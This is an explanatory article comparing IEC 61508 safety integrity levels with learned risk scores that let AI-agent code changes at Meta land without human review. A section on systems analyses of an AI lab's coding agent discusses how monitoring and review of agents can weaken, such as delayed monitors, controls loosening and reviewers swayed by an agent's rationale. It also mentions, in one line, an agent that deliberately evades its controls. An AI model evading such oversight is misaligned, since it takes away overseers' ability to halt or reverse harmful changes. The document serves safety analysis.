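# Fixed safety integrity levels and learned risk scores in governing an AI agent's code changes

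## What a safety integrity level is and what a learned risk score is

A code change is a proposed edit to software that people review and release as a unit. Landing a change means merging it into the shared codebase, from which it goes to production. When AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out a task over many steps) write the changes, human review can become the slowest part of the process. Some organisations therefore use a trained model to give each change a learned risk score, a number that estimates how likely the change is to cause harm. Some low-scoring changes then land without human review.

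Engineers who protect chemical plants, railways and machines have long had to decide how far they may rely on an automatic device, and they use a different kind of number to do so. Their general standard is IEC 61508, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1998. Under it, each protective function gets one of four fixed safety integrity levels (SILs) before anyone designs the equipment, and independent assessors review the work. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Voting on Part 1 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The main changes that IEC (2026) lists for it concern AI, human factors, security, competence and the independence of checkers, and do not alter the four levels.

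Doubts about software shaped the standard. Before the 1980s, plants ran their shutdown logic on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers questioned whether they belonged in a protection system at all, according to the university course text *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026). Their three concerns also apply to an agent's code changes: software was harder to verify than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for long periods until particular conditions triggered them, and people could modify it so easily that any update might introduce a new fault.

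### From a hazard to a level

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation could protect against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

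The analysis begins with the equipment under control, which is the plant or machine whose hazards the engineers want to understand. It excludes protection systems, because engineers add those only after they have seen how dangerous the equipment is without them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is a significant event that may lead to an accident if nothing stops it. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the rotating drum and the water are hazards, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs, which can cause anything from a wet floor to crushed fingers. By analogy, the equipment under control for software is the service that the code runs, and a hazardous event might be a payment system charging every customer twice.

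A safety function is the action that a protection system must perform to prevent or limit one identified hazardous event. In an example from the IEC guide, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which operators lift for cleaning. The hazard analysis shows that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable this function must be, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. Here, the required safety integrity level is SIL 2. That level applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake. If one system performs several safety functions without enough independence between them, the strictest level among them applies to the entire system.

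Behind the level lies a comparison with the tolerable risk, the amount of risk that an authority, a company or society has decided to accept. The standard supplies a framework for that comparison and does not prescribe a level for any particular function. The gap between the two risks is the risk reduction factor:

risk reduction factor = initial risk ÷ tolerable risk

Suppose, following an example of Lundteigen's, that the pressure in an unprotected tank would exceed its design limit once in 5 years, and that the owner will tolerate this only once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction factor is (1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000. A single safety function providing all of this reduction could fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of 0.0005. Engineers could also split the reduction between a function that fails at most once in 100 times and a different kind of safety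 system that fails at most once in 20. Together these give 100 × 20 = 2,000, but only if no single fault can disable both.

### The two SIL tables

The first table covers low-demand functions, which the equipment needs less than once a year. The measure for these functions is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the risk reduction factor is 1 divided by that probability.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
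|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 or more, below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 or more, below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 or more, below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 or more, below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |

The tank's single function, at 0.0005, needs SIL 3. In the split version, the function is at 0.01, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2.

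The second table covers functions that the equipment calls on once a year or more, and functions that run continuously as part of normal operation. For these, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH), which the right-hand column converts into years.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ or more, below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
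| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ or more, below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ or more, below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ or more, below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

Both tables stop at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, respectively. IEC allows no better claim for a single system because it considers these figures the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Some industries exclude SIL 4, the highest level, as unrealistic, while railway signalling depends on it. A function that cuts risk by less than a factor of ten falls below SIL 1. In layers of protection analysis, a common method for allocating levels, engineers also credit a plant's ordinary control system with a factor of ten at most. Lundteigen reports that they do so because nobody can argue that such a system is more reliable than the weakest acceptable safety function.

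### Why the level also governs how people work

The value of a probability of failure depends on which failures it counts. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia separates random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, from systematic faults, which come from errors in specification and design. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve sticks by collecting records from many valves. But a design error is present in every copy of the product and causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic.

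Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, relate the ranges in the tables to random hardware failures. IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", so the standard attaches working methods to each level and makes them stricter as the level rises. A team that meets all the requirements may claim the target figure for its function, although nobody has measured how much design errors contribute to its failures.

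Teams must document every step of development at all four levels, but the required effectiveness of that documentation is low at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. For software written from scratch, the standard makes no recommendation about computer-aided checking of error-prone language constructs at SIL 1 and SIL 2, but highly recommends it at SIL 3 and SIL 4, where a team that skips it must explain why. On a safety controller made by the engineering company ABB, the level also restricts the programming language. Programmers may use the sequential function chart, a graphical language, only up to SIL 2, and a text language up to SIL 3 if they write no loops.

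Even for hardware, the standard supplements calculation with a minimum number of faults that each part of a safety function must survive. Without this rule, which Lundteigen compares to brake pads, optimistic failure data could justify too simple a design. The link between working methods and failure rates is the weaker part of the scheme because it rests on industrial experience and judgement. Nobody can show that the methods for SIL 3 leave a tenth as many dangerous design errors as those for SIL 2.

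These demands apply across a safety lifecycle of 16 phases. The first five cover the concept, the scope, the hazard and risk analysis, the safety requirements and their allocation to particular functions. Phases 6 to 8 cover planning, and phases 9 to 13 cover the protection from specification to installation and validation. The last three are operation, modification and decommissioning. During operation, staff record failures and recalculate the probability of failure from real data. If the function performs worse than its level requires, they test it more often or replace equipment, but the level does not change. When a modification is proposed, staff return to whichever earlier phase it affects. For example, changing the pressure at which a valve closes may require them to reopen the hazard analysis.

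### How a learned risk score works

To build a learned risk score, developers gather past code changes and mark the ones that led to incidents. They train a model on these examples until it tends to score the marked changes higher than the others. The model then scores each new change using the edit itself and facts about it, such as which files it touches.

A risk score affects how a change is handled only through thresholds that people set, which are the scores at which a change moves from one risk tier to another. The tier determines which checks the change must pass before landing. For example, a company might require only automated tests below 0.02, one human reviewer from 0.02 up to 0.2, and two reviewers above that. Raising a threshold lets more changes through quickly, including more harmful ones.

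Meta has built such a model, the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is its word for a code change), by further training a version of its Llama language model. From the code and its metadata, the model predicts the likelihood that a change will cause a production incident, and it highlights the snippets that look risky. Meta used it early on to relax code freezes. Some teams had barred engineers from shipping code in sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping week, and the score let them land the lower-risk changes instead. During one partner event in 2024, Meta landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, and it describes the effect on production as minimal. That figure doesn't measure what share of harmful changes the score caught. Meta counts 19 uses of its risk tools, and a system called RADAR uses a learned score to help decide which changes land without human review.

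### A requirement and a prediction

For a safety function, a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 is a requirement that the protection fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. A code change's risk score of 0.005 is instead a forecast about something the protection is supposed to examine. If the model's scores are accurate as probabilities, about one in 200 changes like this one would cause an incident.

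If operating data show that a SIL 2 function is outside its range, the owner has failed to meet a requirement and has to act. But if a change that scored 0.005 brings the service down, nobody has necessarily failed, because one-in-200 events sometimes happen. Finding out whether the score was wrong takes a long run of scored changes, since a single outcome can't show it.

Engineers also set a SIL before they design the protection, and it stands until someone reopens the hazard analysis. A model computes a new risk score for each change, and after retraining it may score an identical change differently. A SIL reflects both how often a hazardous event would occur and how bad it would be, whereas a score like Meta's estimates likelihood. So a spelling correction on a settings page and a one-line edit to the code that deletes customer accounts could receive the same score.

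The miss rate of a gate is a closer counterpart to the probability of failure on demand. A gate is any check that can stop a code change from landing, and its miss rate is the share of harmful changes it lets through. The model and its threshold together form a gate, and each harmful change is a demand on it. An organisation can require the gate to meet a level fixed in advance. If harmful changes of the relevant kind arrive more than once a year, the second SIL table is the better comparison; otherwise, the first is.

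### Most software lies outside the standard

IEC 61508 is mainly concerned with electrical and programmable systems whose failure could hurt people or damage the environment. IEC's examples include railway signalling, emergency shutdown in chemical plants and any decision-support tool whose wrong answers affect safety. An agent might edit code in such systems, and there the standard applies as written, including its restrictions on AI. Most of the software that agents work on, such as online shops, social networks and office tools, is not safety-related in this sense. The standard is also not a law. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, and regulators, customers and the standards of particular industries give them force.

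Most organisations mainly need to know whether they can borrow the method, and the IEC gives some encouragement. According to its guide, companies can use the standard for systems that protect equipment or products, where the loss would be economic. The IEC also suggests that the requirements not tied to electrical technology, such as those for documentation, the management of functional safety, independent assessment and competence, might be useful for other safety-related systems. Applying them to the code behind a web shop goes beyond that suggestion, and a company that does so has no grounds for advertising a SIL.

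## How Meta uses a learned score to land code changes without human review

Meta (2022) wrote on its engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". By May 2026, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) had landed more than 331,000 code changes without waiting for a human reviewer.

Meta built RADAR because code was arriving faster than people could read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that changes landed by humans contained about twice as much code as a year earlier, and that each developer produced 51% more changes a month. It attributes over 80% of that increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

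RADAR relies on two learned components, the Diff Risk Score and a language model that reads each change. The score is older, and Meta developed it for a different purpose.

### A score built for code freezes

Meta's first code freezes stopped all changes during certain periods of high risk and heavy use. Later, Meta restricted only changes to folders where a mistake seemed most likely to cause an incident. An expert for each area of the codebase listed these folders. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) checked the lists against past incidents. The lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of incidents. The researchers also tested logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. A model that rated files by facts such as their size and earlier incidents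 caught 56% of incidents while holding back the same share of changes. A version that rated whole changes caught 60.8%.

Engineers set a threshold by running the model on three to six months of past changes. To hold back 20% of changes, for example, they found the score that 20% of past changes exceeded. In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta held back 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed and incidents fell by 52%, although other improvements during the year may explain part of the drop in incidents.

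The regression also associated more reviewers with higher risk. Mockus and colleagues attribute this kind of result to experienced engineers giving dangerous changes more scrutiny. They didn't want developers to read the model as advice to drop reviewers, so they looked for other predictors that worked about as well. A score can therefore predict incidents without showing what would make a change safer.

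Next, a language model read the code itself. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several models on older changes and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, a period with 305 incidents. They ranked the changes by score and counted how many incidents holding back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% would have caught. Meta used the 5% level for weekends, 10% for periods of medium impact on users and 50% for periods of high impact.

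| Method | Incidents caught, holding back 5% | Holding back 10% | Holding back 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model without training on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| The same model after training on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The language model did worse than the regression until the researchers trained it on changes that had caused incidents and changes that hadn't. It had also learned from Meta's past code changes, and it beat a model more than twice its size that had learned only from finished code. On 160 incidents in another part of the company, it caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% at the three levels, so its advantage extended beyond the organisation that supplied the training data. Abreu (2024) said in the talk *Moving Fast and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* that Meta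 planned to replace the regression with the language model in production.

The researchers trained the model to output 1 for a change that causes an incident and 0 for one that doesn't. The score is the probability the model assigns to 1. Because incidents are so rare, the researchers adjusted the training examples until one in six had caused an incident, compared with about one in 590 in the test data. Unless someone corrects for this difference, a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of an incident. Meta mainly uses the score to rank changes, and the correction matters less for that.

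*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version built on a larger Llama model. It reports that about two in a thousand changes cause outages, and that engineers often see the score as a black box. To help explain the score, the researchers highlighted the two blocks of code in each change to which the model gave the most attention. In past outages, these blocks included the faulty lines 54% of the time. Of the 55 pieces of feedback engineers sent on the highlights, 48 were negative.

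### Prime Video's model

Amazon Prime Video also has code freezes, which it imposes during live sports broadcasts. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses only the change itself, without facts about the developer, which raise privacy concerns, or the project's history, which new projects lack. A language model measures features such as how deeply the code nests conditions, and style checkers count rule violations. A conventional machine-learning model then turns 28 such features into a score. This worked far better than asking a language model directly for a verdict.

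Kurup and colleagues measure recall, the share of risky changes that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged changes that are risky. F1 combines the two into one number, at best 1. Averaged over Prime Video's data and a public collection of open-source changes, the best model reached a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81. On Prime Video's data alone, recall was 0.788, precision 0.926 and F1 0.846. The model therefore missed about 21% of the risky changes there, or some 32 of only 149. The test also mixed older and newer changes, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it had to judge. Meta avoided this in its 2024 test by training on earlier changes and testing on later ones.

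High precision is also easier to reach at Prime Video because about 5% of changes there lead to an incident report, compared with about 0.2% at Meta. If the model kept the same recall and false alarm rate at Meta, its precision would fall from 93% to roughly 32%.

Kurup and colleagues intend the model to flag changes for human review. They had not yet tried it in "shadow mode", in which a model scores live changes without affecting them. RADAR instead uses its score to select changes that can skip human review.

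### How a change passes through RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Changes from automated sources fall into three groups:

- A deterministic codemod is a script that makes one fully specified edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function call. Engineers approve the script once, and its changes then skip both the score and the AI reviewer.
- An AI codemod has a language model write the edits. Because the edits can vary, each one must pass the checks separately.
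- A runbook is a prepared prompt for RACER, Meta's coding agent, and covers one type of task, such as deleting unused code.

The table shows the usual requirements for each source.

| Source of the change | Score threshold | AI review of each change | 60-day clean record | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | No | No |
| AI codemod | Safest 20% (P20) | Yes | No | No |
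| RACER runbook | Safest 20% (P20), or safest 50% (P50) if on an approved list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human author | Safest 5% (P5) | Yes | No | No |

**The source's record.** Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents and landed a minimum number of changes. Its rates of human rejections and of reverts, in which engineers undo a landed change, must also be low. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that one. A record without incidents is stronger evidence when it covers more changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number. A runbook with a 0.2% chance of causing an incident with each change has an 82% chance of landing 100 changes without one, but only a 14% chance of landing 1,000.

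Meta also gives each runbook a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if a trusted runbook goes wrong. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas.

A change goes to a human reviewer, whatever its risk score, if it touches open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code within the scope of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company financial reporting.

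RADAR's thresholds are percentiles. P20, for example, admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores. A percentile sets the share of changes that pass but doesn't limit how risky they can be. If agents began to write generally more dangerous code and Meta recalculated the percentiles from that code, the same share would still pass.

A language model then reviews the change for signs of safety, such as dead code removal or added tests, and signs of risk, such as logic errors or exposed passwords. It can approve the change only if it finds no signs of risk and places every part in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The model rates its own confidence, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often it is wrong when it gives an 8.

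An approved change from an automated source waits a set time before it lands, and a person can still reject it during that time. A change that fails any check goes to human review.

Changes by human authors go through two stages. The author must hold an eligible role or have committed more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to a group that takes turns responding to incidents. A change that passes the first stage can land at once, and a human reviews it afterwards. If it also meets the stricter criteria of the second stage, nobody has to review it. Engineers use AI to write some of the changes they submit under their own names, so some AI-written code goes through these same stages.

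### Fixed rules and local thresholds

Most of RADAR is fixed rules. People decide in advance which code is off limits, which sources may take part, how many changes they may land and what record they need. Only the score and the AI reviewer are learned. The threshold combines a fixed rule with the learned score, since people choose the percentile and the model determines which changes fall within it.

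The 60-day record resembles IEC 61508's practice of recording failures during operation and acting on them. RADAR's exclusions are less like a safety integrity level, because they mostly follow legal and organisational categories rather than a hazard analysis. Code outside the excluded categories could still bring down a service that millions of people use.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own score thresholds, choose which automated sources to allow and decide whether changes may land before human review. Adams and colleagues describe one organisation, OrgA, whose threshold for automated changes is so loose that the score effectively stops none of them, and which relies on the AI reviewer instead. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe OrgA as applying the 50% and 20% thresholds. Under either description, a change that waits for a human reviewer in one organisation could land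 without one in another.

Functional safety also lets owners tolerate different amounts of risk, but each owner has to state that amount before engineers can derive a safety integrity level from it. Adams and colleagues describe thresholds that reflect each organisation's "risk appetite", but give no number of incidents a year that any organisation has agreed to accept.

### Results of the rollout

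RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues reported their results. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents. If other changes cause outages at the rate Liu and colleagues mention, two in a thousand, the rate for RADAR-reviewed changes would be one in 25,000, or about 21 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed.

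These ratios don't show that removing the human reviewer was safe, because RADAR selects changes that look harmless. Deleting an unused function would probably cause fewer incidents than adding a payment feature, no matter who reviewed the changes. A fair comparison would match RADAR's changes with equally simple ones that humans reviewed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that unmeasured differences could affect the results.

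The 2024 test gives a rough idea of how much the score alone might contribute. With the best model, the safer half of changes accounted for 11.5% of incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the riskier half's. Meta's score may have improved since then, but much of the difference between an eighth and a fiftieth probably comes from the choice of sources, the exclusions and the AI reviewer, so a company that copied only the score probably wouldn't get RADAR's results.

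Adams and colleagues calculate RADAR's revert and incident rates per reviewed change, although RADAR landed only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, and the rates for other changes are per landed change, RADAR's revert rate per landed change would be just over half that of other changes, and its incident rate about one thirty-first. The difference in revert rates would then be much less impressive than the reported one.

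According to one footnote, experts examined every production incident. They appear to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But Adams and colleagues don't explain how the experts decided this, and once a fault is known, it's hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

#### Relaxing the threshold

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a score threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes. That figure can exceed 50% because some changes skip the score and the eligible changes may be safer than average.

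Adams and colleagues conclude that the relaxation raised the approval rate "without degrading safety". However, they give no approval rate from before the relaxation, and their safety figures combine changes reviewed before and after it. For example, 400,000 changes could have gone through under the old threshold and caused 8 incidents, while the remaining 135,290 went through under the new one and caused 13. The total would still be 21, but the incident rate would have risen almost fivefold. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published totals can't rule it out. Meta was also adding new sources during the rollout, and its models and rules may have changed too, so even separate figures might not isolate the effect of the threshold.

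*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Meta that used the same score. The trial covered more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%, some of which were randomly chosen to get an additional reviewer and a warning before landing. This increased the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. Because the trial used the score itself to measure the outcome, it doesn't show that fewer incidents followed.

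Meta could send a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and compare their outcomes with those of the changes that land without review. If only one change in 25,000 leads to an incident, Meta would need 500,000 changes in each group to observe about 20 incidents per group. Reverts are probably more common, so Meta could compare revert rates sooner, though engineers sometimes revert a change only as a precaution.

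#### Speed and the total number of incidents

The evidence that RADAR saves time is also observational. Adams and colleagues report that the median time in review was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for human-reviewed ones, and that the median time from submission to closing was lower by "over 330%". No duration can fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Some of the difference may exist because RADAR tends to select simple changes.

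All of RADAR's safety figures are rates per change, which can improve even as the number of incidents grows. Company-wide figures from a Reuters investigation, relayed in InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), seem to show this pattern. The number of code changes at Meta rose by 220% in a year, while major incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. If both figures cover the same period, incidents per change fell by more than half. Staff still spent 70% more time dealing with incidents. The figures don't link the increase in incidents to RADAR.

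Functional safety defines tolerable risk as a frequency over time, such as once in 10,000 years for the pressure tank. If one in every 25,000 changes that a gate lands is harmful, a service that lands 100 changes a day would average one incident about every eight months. At the same rate per change, a service that lands 1,000 a day would average one about every 25 days.

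## Assigning a fixed level to what a code change could break

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 first work out what a bad code change could do to the service, how often such changes arrive and how much harm the owner will accept. They then decide how dependable the checks on a change must be. Meta's account of RADAR, by contrast, begins with the checks.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives a reason for this order: meeting the criteria for a SIL helps reduce risk but doesn't identify it. A team could build a very dependable gate against double charging and still overlook a change that stops all payments.

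An AI agent proposes 2,000 changes a day to a hypothetical payment service, and the owner wants most of them merged without human review.

### Drawing the boundary and listing hazardous events

The team first decides what counts as the equipment under control. Lundteigen advises engineers to split up a large system such as a ship, because the risks differ between areas, but not too finely, because analysing the propeller without the engine would miss how they affect each other. For the payment service, a sensible boundary includes the program that charges cards, its database, the settings it reads and its connections to banks. A single folder would be too small, since an edit to a shared library elsewhere could make the service charge customers twice.

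The gates stay outside the boundary, as protection systems do in IEC 61508. This leaves a gap if the agent can also edit the automated tests or the settings that control a release. Such an edit doesn't directly harm the service, so an analysis of the service alone wouldn't list it, but it weakens the protection against every later change. The team therefore also needs to analyse the gates as a second system with its own hazards.

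The team can list hazardous events by holding a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which experts go through a design section by section and combine each property, such as flow or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Chemical engineers developed the method for processing plants, but Lundteigen reports that people also use it on software logic, since it suits most processes in which something flows. It could therefore suit a payment service, where money and data flow.

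| Guide word | Deviation | Change that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No | The service can't charge anyone | An edit removes a setting needed to connect to the bank |
| More | Customers pay twice | New code repeats a failed charge without checking whether it went through |
| Part of | The customer pays, but no order appears | An edit separates two database steps that must happen together |
| Reverse | The service pays money out instead of collecting it | A calculation loses its minus sign |
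| Other than | The wrong customer pays | New code stores card details under a number that two customers share |
| Late | The charge arrives after the order has expired | An edit moves charges to a slower queue |

For each deviation, the experts also record its causes, its consequences, the existing protection, how often it might happen, how bad it would be and who must deal with it.

HAZOP suits faults in the service itself. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses harm that arises when people and tools all work as intended but act at the wrong moment. Analysts diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then look for unsafe control actions, such as an instruction that someone fails to give, gives at the wrong time or withdraws too early. In the payment service, an engineer might not order the reversal of a bad change until it has corrupted a day's records.

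### Three analyses of an AI lab's coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They reconstructed the company's safeguards mainly from laws and AI developers' published documents. They were concerned about people losing the ability to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

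The researchers used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check the developers' published plans for missing responsibilities and feedback. The plans covered monitoring and access controls in some detail, but the researchers found that they named nobody to maintain the access policy, assess catastrophic risk, pause or restrict the agent, or report incidents. They also found a named officer who could expand the agent's use before an audit, but no officer with the matching power to reduce it. The developers may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly.

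Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards, including safeguards too weak for the model the company is running. One unsafe control action was stopping the agent too late because either the warning or the decision took too long. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring system reviews an agent's work after a 30-minute delay. The payment service's agent would propose about 42 changes in that time.

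They used the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to harm without anything having failed. They described four patterns:

- **Controls loosen together.** Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alarms that never catch anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while changes multiply. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them weaken protection at once.
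- **A new model arrives.** The agent's behaviour changes overnight, while staff have tuned the monitoring to its predecessor.
- **The agent's code becomes the norm.** As the agent writes more of the tests and documentation, its systematic mistakes enter the material that people use to detect mistakes.
- **Reviewers read the explanation first.** The agent submits a rationale with its code, and even a careful reviewer may end up confirming the rationale instead of judging the code independently.

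Monitoring often happens after the agent has finished, so a risk score may not be available until the change has already been merged. A score meant to gate changes has to be available before the merge.

These findings are possibilities, since the researchers had no operational data to show whether any of them happens. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly list different ones. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so the four patterns don't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

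Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP because it assumes a process with a clear design intent rather than an adversary. That objection is weaker for the payment service, because the service should charge the right customer once whatever the agent intends. A team could use HAZOP for the service and STPA for the people and gates around it.

The researchers also declined to rank their hazards, because they had no data on how often the hazards occur, and a catastrophic loss of control has no precedent. Engineers can't derive a safety integrity level without a frequency. Ordinary outages are easier to rate because companies keep records of them.

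### From a tolerable rate to a miss rate

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's changes would cause a serious outage if nothing stopped it. At 2,000 changes a day, that is two harmful changes a day, or 730 a year.

The estimate must describe changes before they reach any gate, but incident records include only the harmful changes that got past the existing gates. If the team took the figure of 1 in 1,000 from those records and then reduced it by nine-tenths to account for the changes its tests stop, it would count the tests' effect twice. The service would then have ten times as many outages as the team calculated.

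Next, the owner sets a tolerable rate. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape ways, at most once in 10,000 years. The limit for an individual event that could lead to such a loss is often ten times stricter, so several events can contribute without exceeding the overall limit.

A software company might prefer to set its limit in money. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an invented robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a coding agent. RobotCorp requires a very low risk of injury and less than $10 million in harm from failures in the agent's code. To derive a risk reduction factor from a limit like this, engineers also need a period of time. If a serious outage cost the payment service $2 million and its owner accepted an average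 loss of $200,000 a year, the tolerable rate would be one outage in ten years, or 0.1 a year.

The required risk reduction factor is then 730 ÷ 0.1 = 7,300. Together, the gates may let through at most one in 7,300 harmful changes, a miss rate of about 0.00014.

This result is sensitive to the first estimate. If 2 in 1,000 changes were harmful, or if the agent proposed 4,000 changes a day, the factor would be 14,600.

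### Why the two SIL tables disagree

A miss rate of 0.00014 falls in the SIL 3 band of the table for probability of failure on demand. But the same requirement allows one outage in ten years, or 0.0000114 dangerous failures per hour. In the table for hourly failure rates, that is slightly too frequent even for SIL 1, the least strict level.

Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the tables' figures differ by a factor of 10,000 because the standard rounds a year to 10,000 hours and takes one demand a year as the dividing line. The tables agree at that rate. If the payment service received one harmful change a year and tolerated one outage in ten years, the gates could miss 1 in 10, which lies just outside SIL 1 in both tables. With 730 harmful changes a year, the permitted miss rate would be 730 times lower, which is almost three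 levels stricter, while the permitted number of outages per hour would stay the same.

The hourly table suits equipment that breaks down and stays broken. A relay that breaks once in ten years causes about one accident every ten years, whether the plant needs it twice a day or 200 times a day. The accident follows within hours of the breakdown at the lower rate and sooner at the higher one.

A classifier can miss a harmful change even when it is working normally. Each harmful change is another chance for a miss, so at the same miss rate, twice as many harmful changes will cause about twice as many outages.

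Because harmful changes arrive more than once a year, the standard's rule is to use the hourly table. That table correctly rates one outage in ten years as a modest target for safety equipment, but it doesn't show how accurate the gates must be. A company that looked only at the hourly figure might conclude that its gates needed no special care, although they have to catch all but one of 7,300 harmful changes.

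*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) criticises the hourly bands for a related reason. Some legitimate safety systems have targets between one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours and one in 100,000 hours, which no SIL covers. The payment service's target, one in 87,600 hours, falls in this gap. Bishop suggests extending the bands to include such systems. This would give the payment service's target a SIL, but the company would still need to state the miss rate and the number of harmful changes it expects.

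### Dividing the reduction among several layers

The factor of 7,300 can be split across several gates, and layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for dividing it. Analysts give each cause of a hazardous event its own row in a table, where they enter how often the cause occurs and the probability that each protective layer fails to stop it. They enter 1 for any layer that can't help against that cause. They multiply the values in each row, add the results and compare the total with the tolerable rate.

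In one of Lundteigen's examples, the existing protection layers reduce overpressure in a tank to once in 833 years, but the owner will tolerate it only once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function that fails one time in 20 reduces the overpressure to about once in 16,700 years.

The payment service has automated tests and a staged rollout, which releases each change to a small share of users first so that engineers can undo it before it affects everyone. Suppose the team credits each safeguard with reducing risk by a factor of ten.

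| Layer | Harmful changes it fails to stop | Serious outages left per year |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | All | 730 |
| Automated tests | 1 in 10 | 73 |
| Staged rollout | 1 in 10 | 7.3 |
| Learned score, with human review of high-scoring changes | 1 in 73 | 0.1 |

The score and the reviewers must provide the remaining factor of 73 by stopping 98.6% of the harmful changes that reach them. Their probability of failure on demand would then be about 0.014, which is in the SIL 1 band.

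Even this is far beyond the published results for Meta's score. Holding back half of all changes in the 2024 test would have cut incidents by a factor of about 9. At that rate, the payment service would have a serious outage about every 14 months, and reviewers would have to read 1,000 changes a day. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers stop every harmful change the model sends them. If they missed 1 in 50, even a perfect model couldn't cut incidents by a factor of 73.

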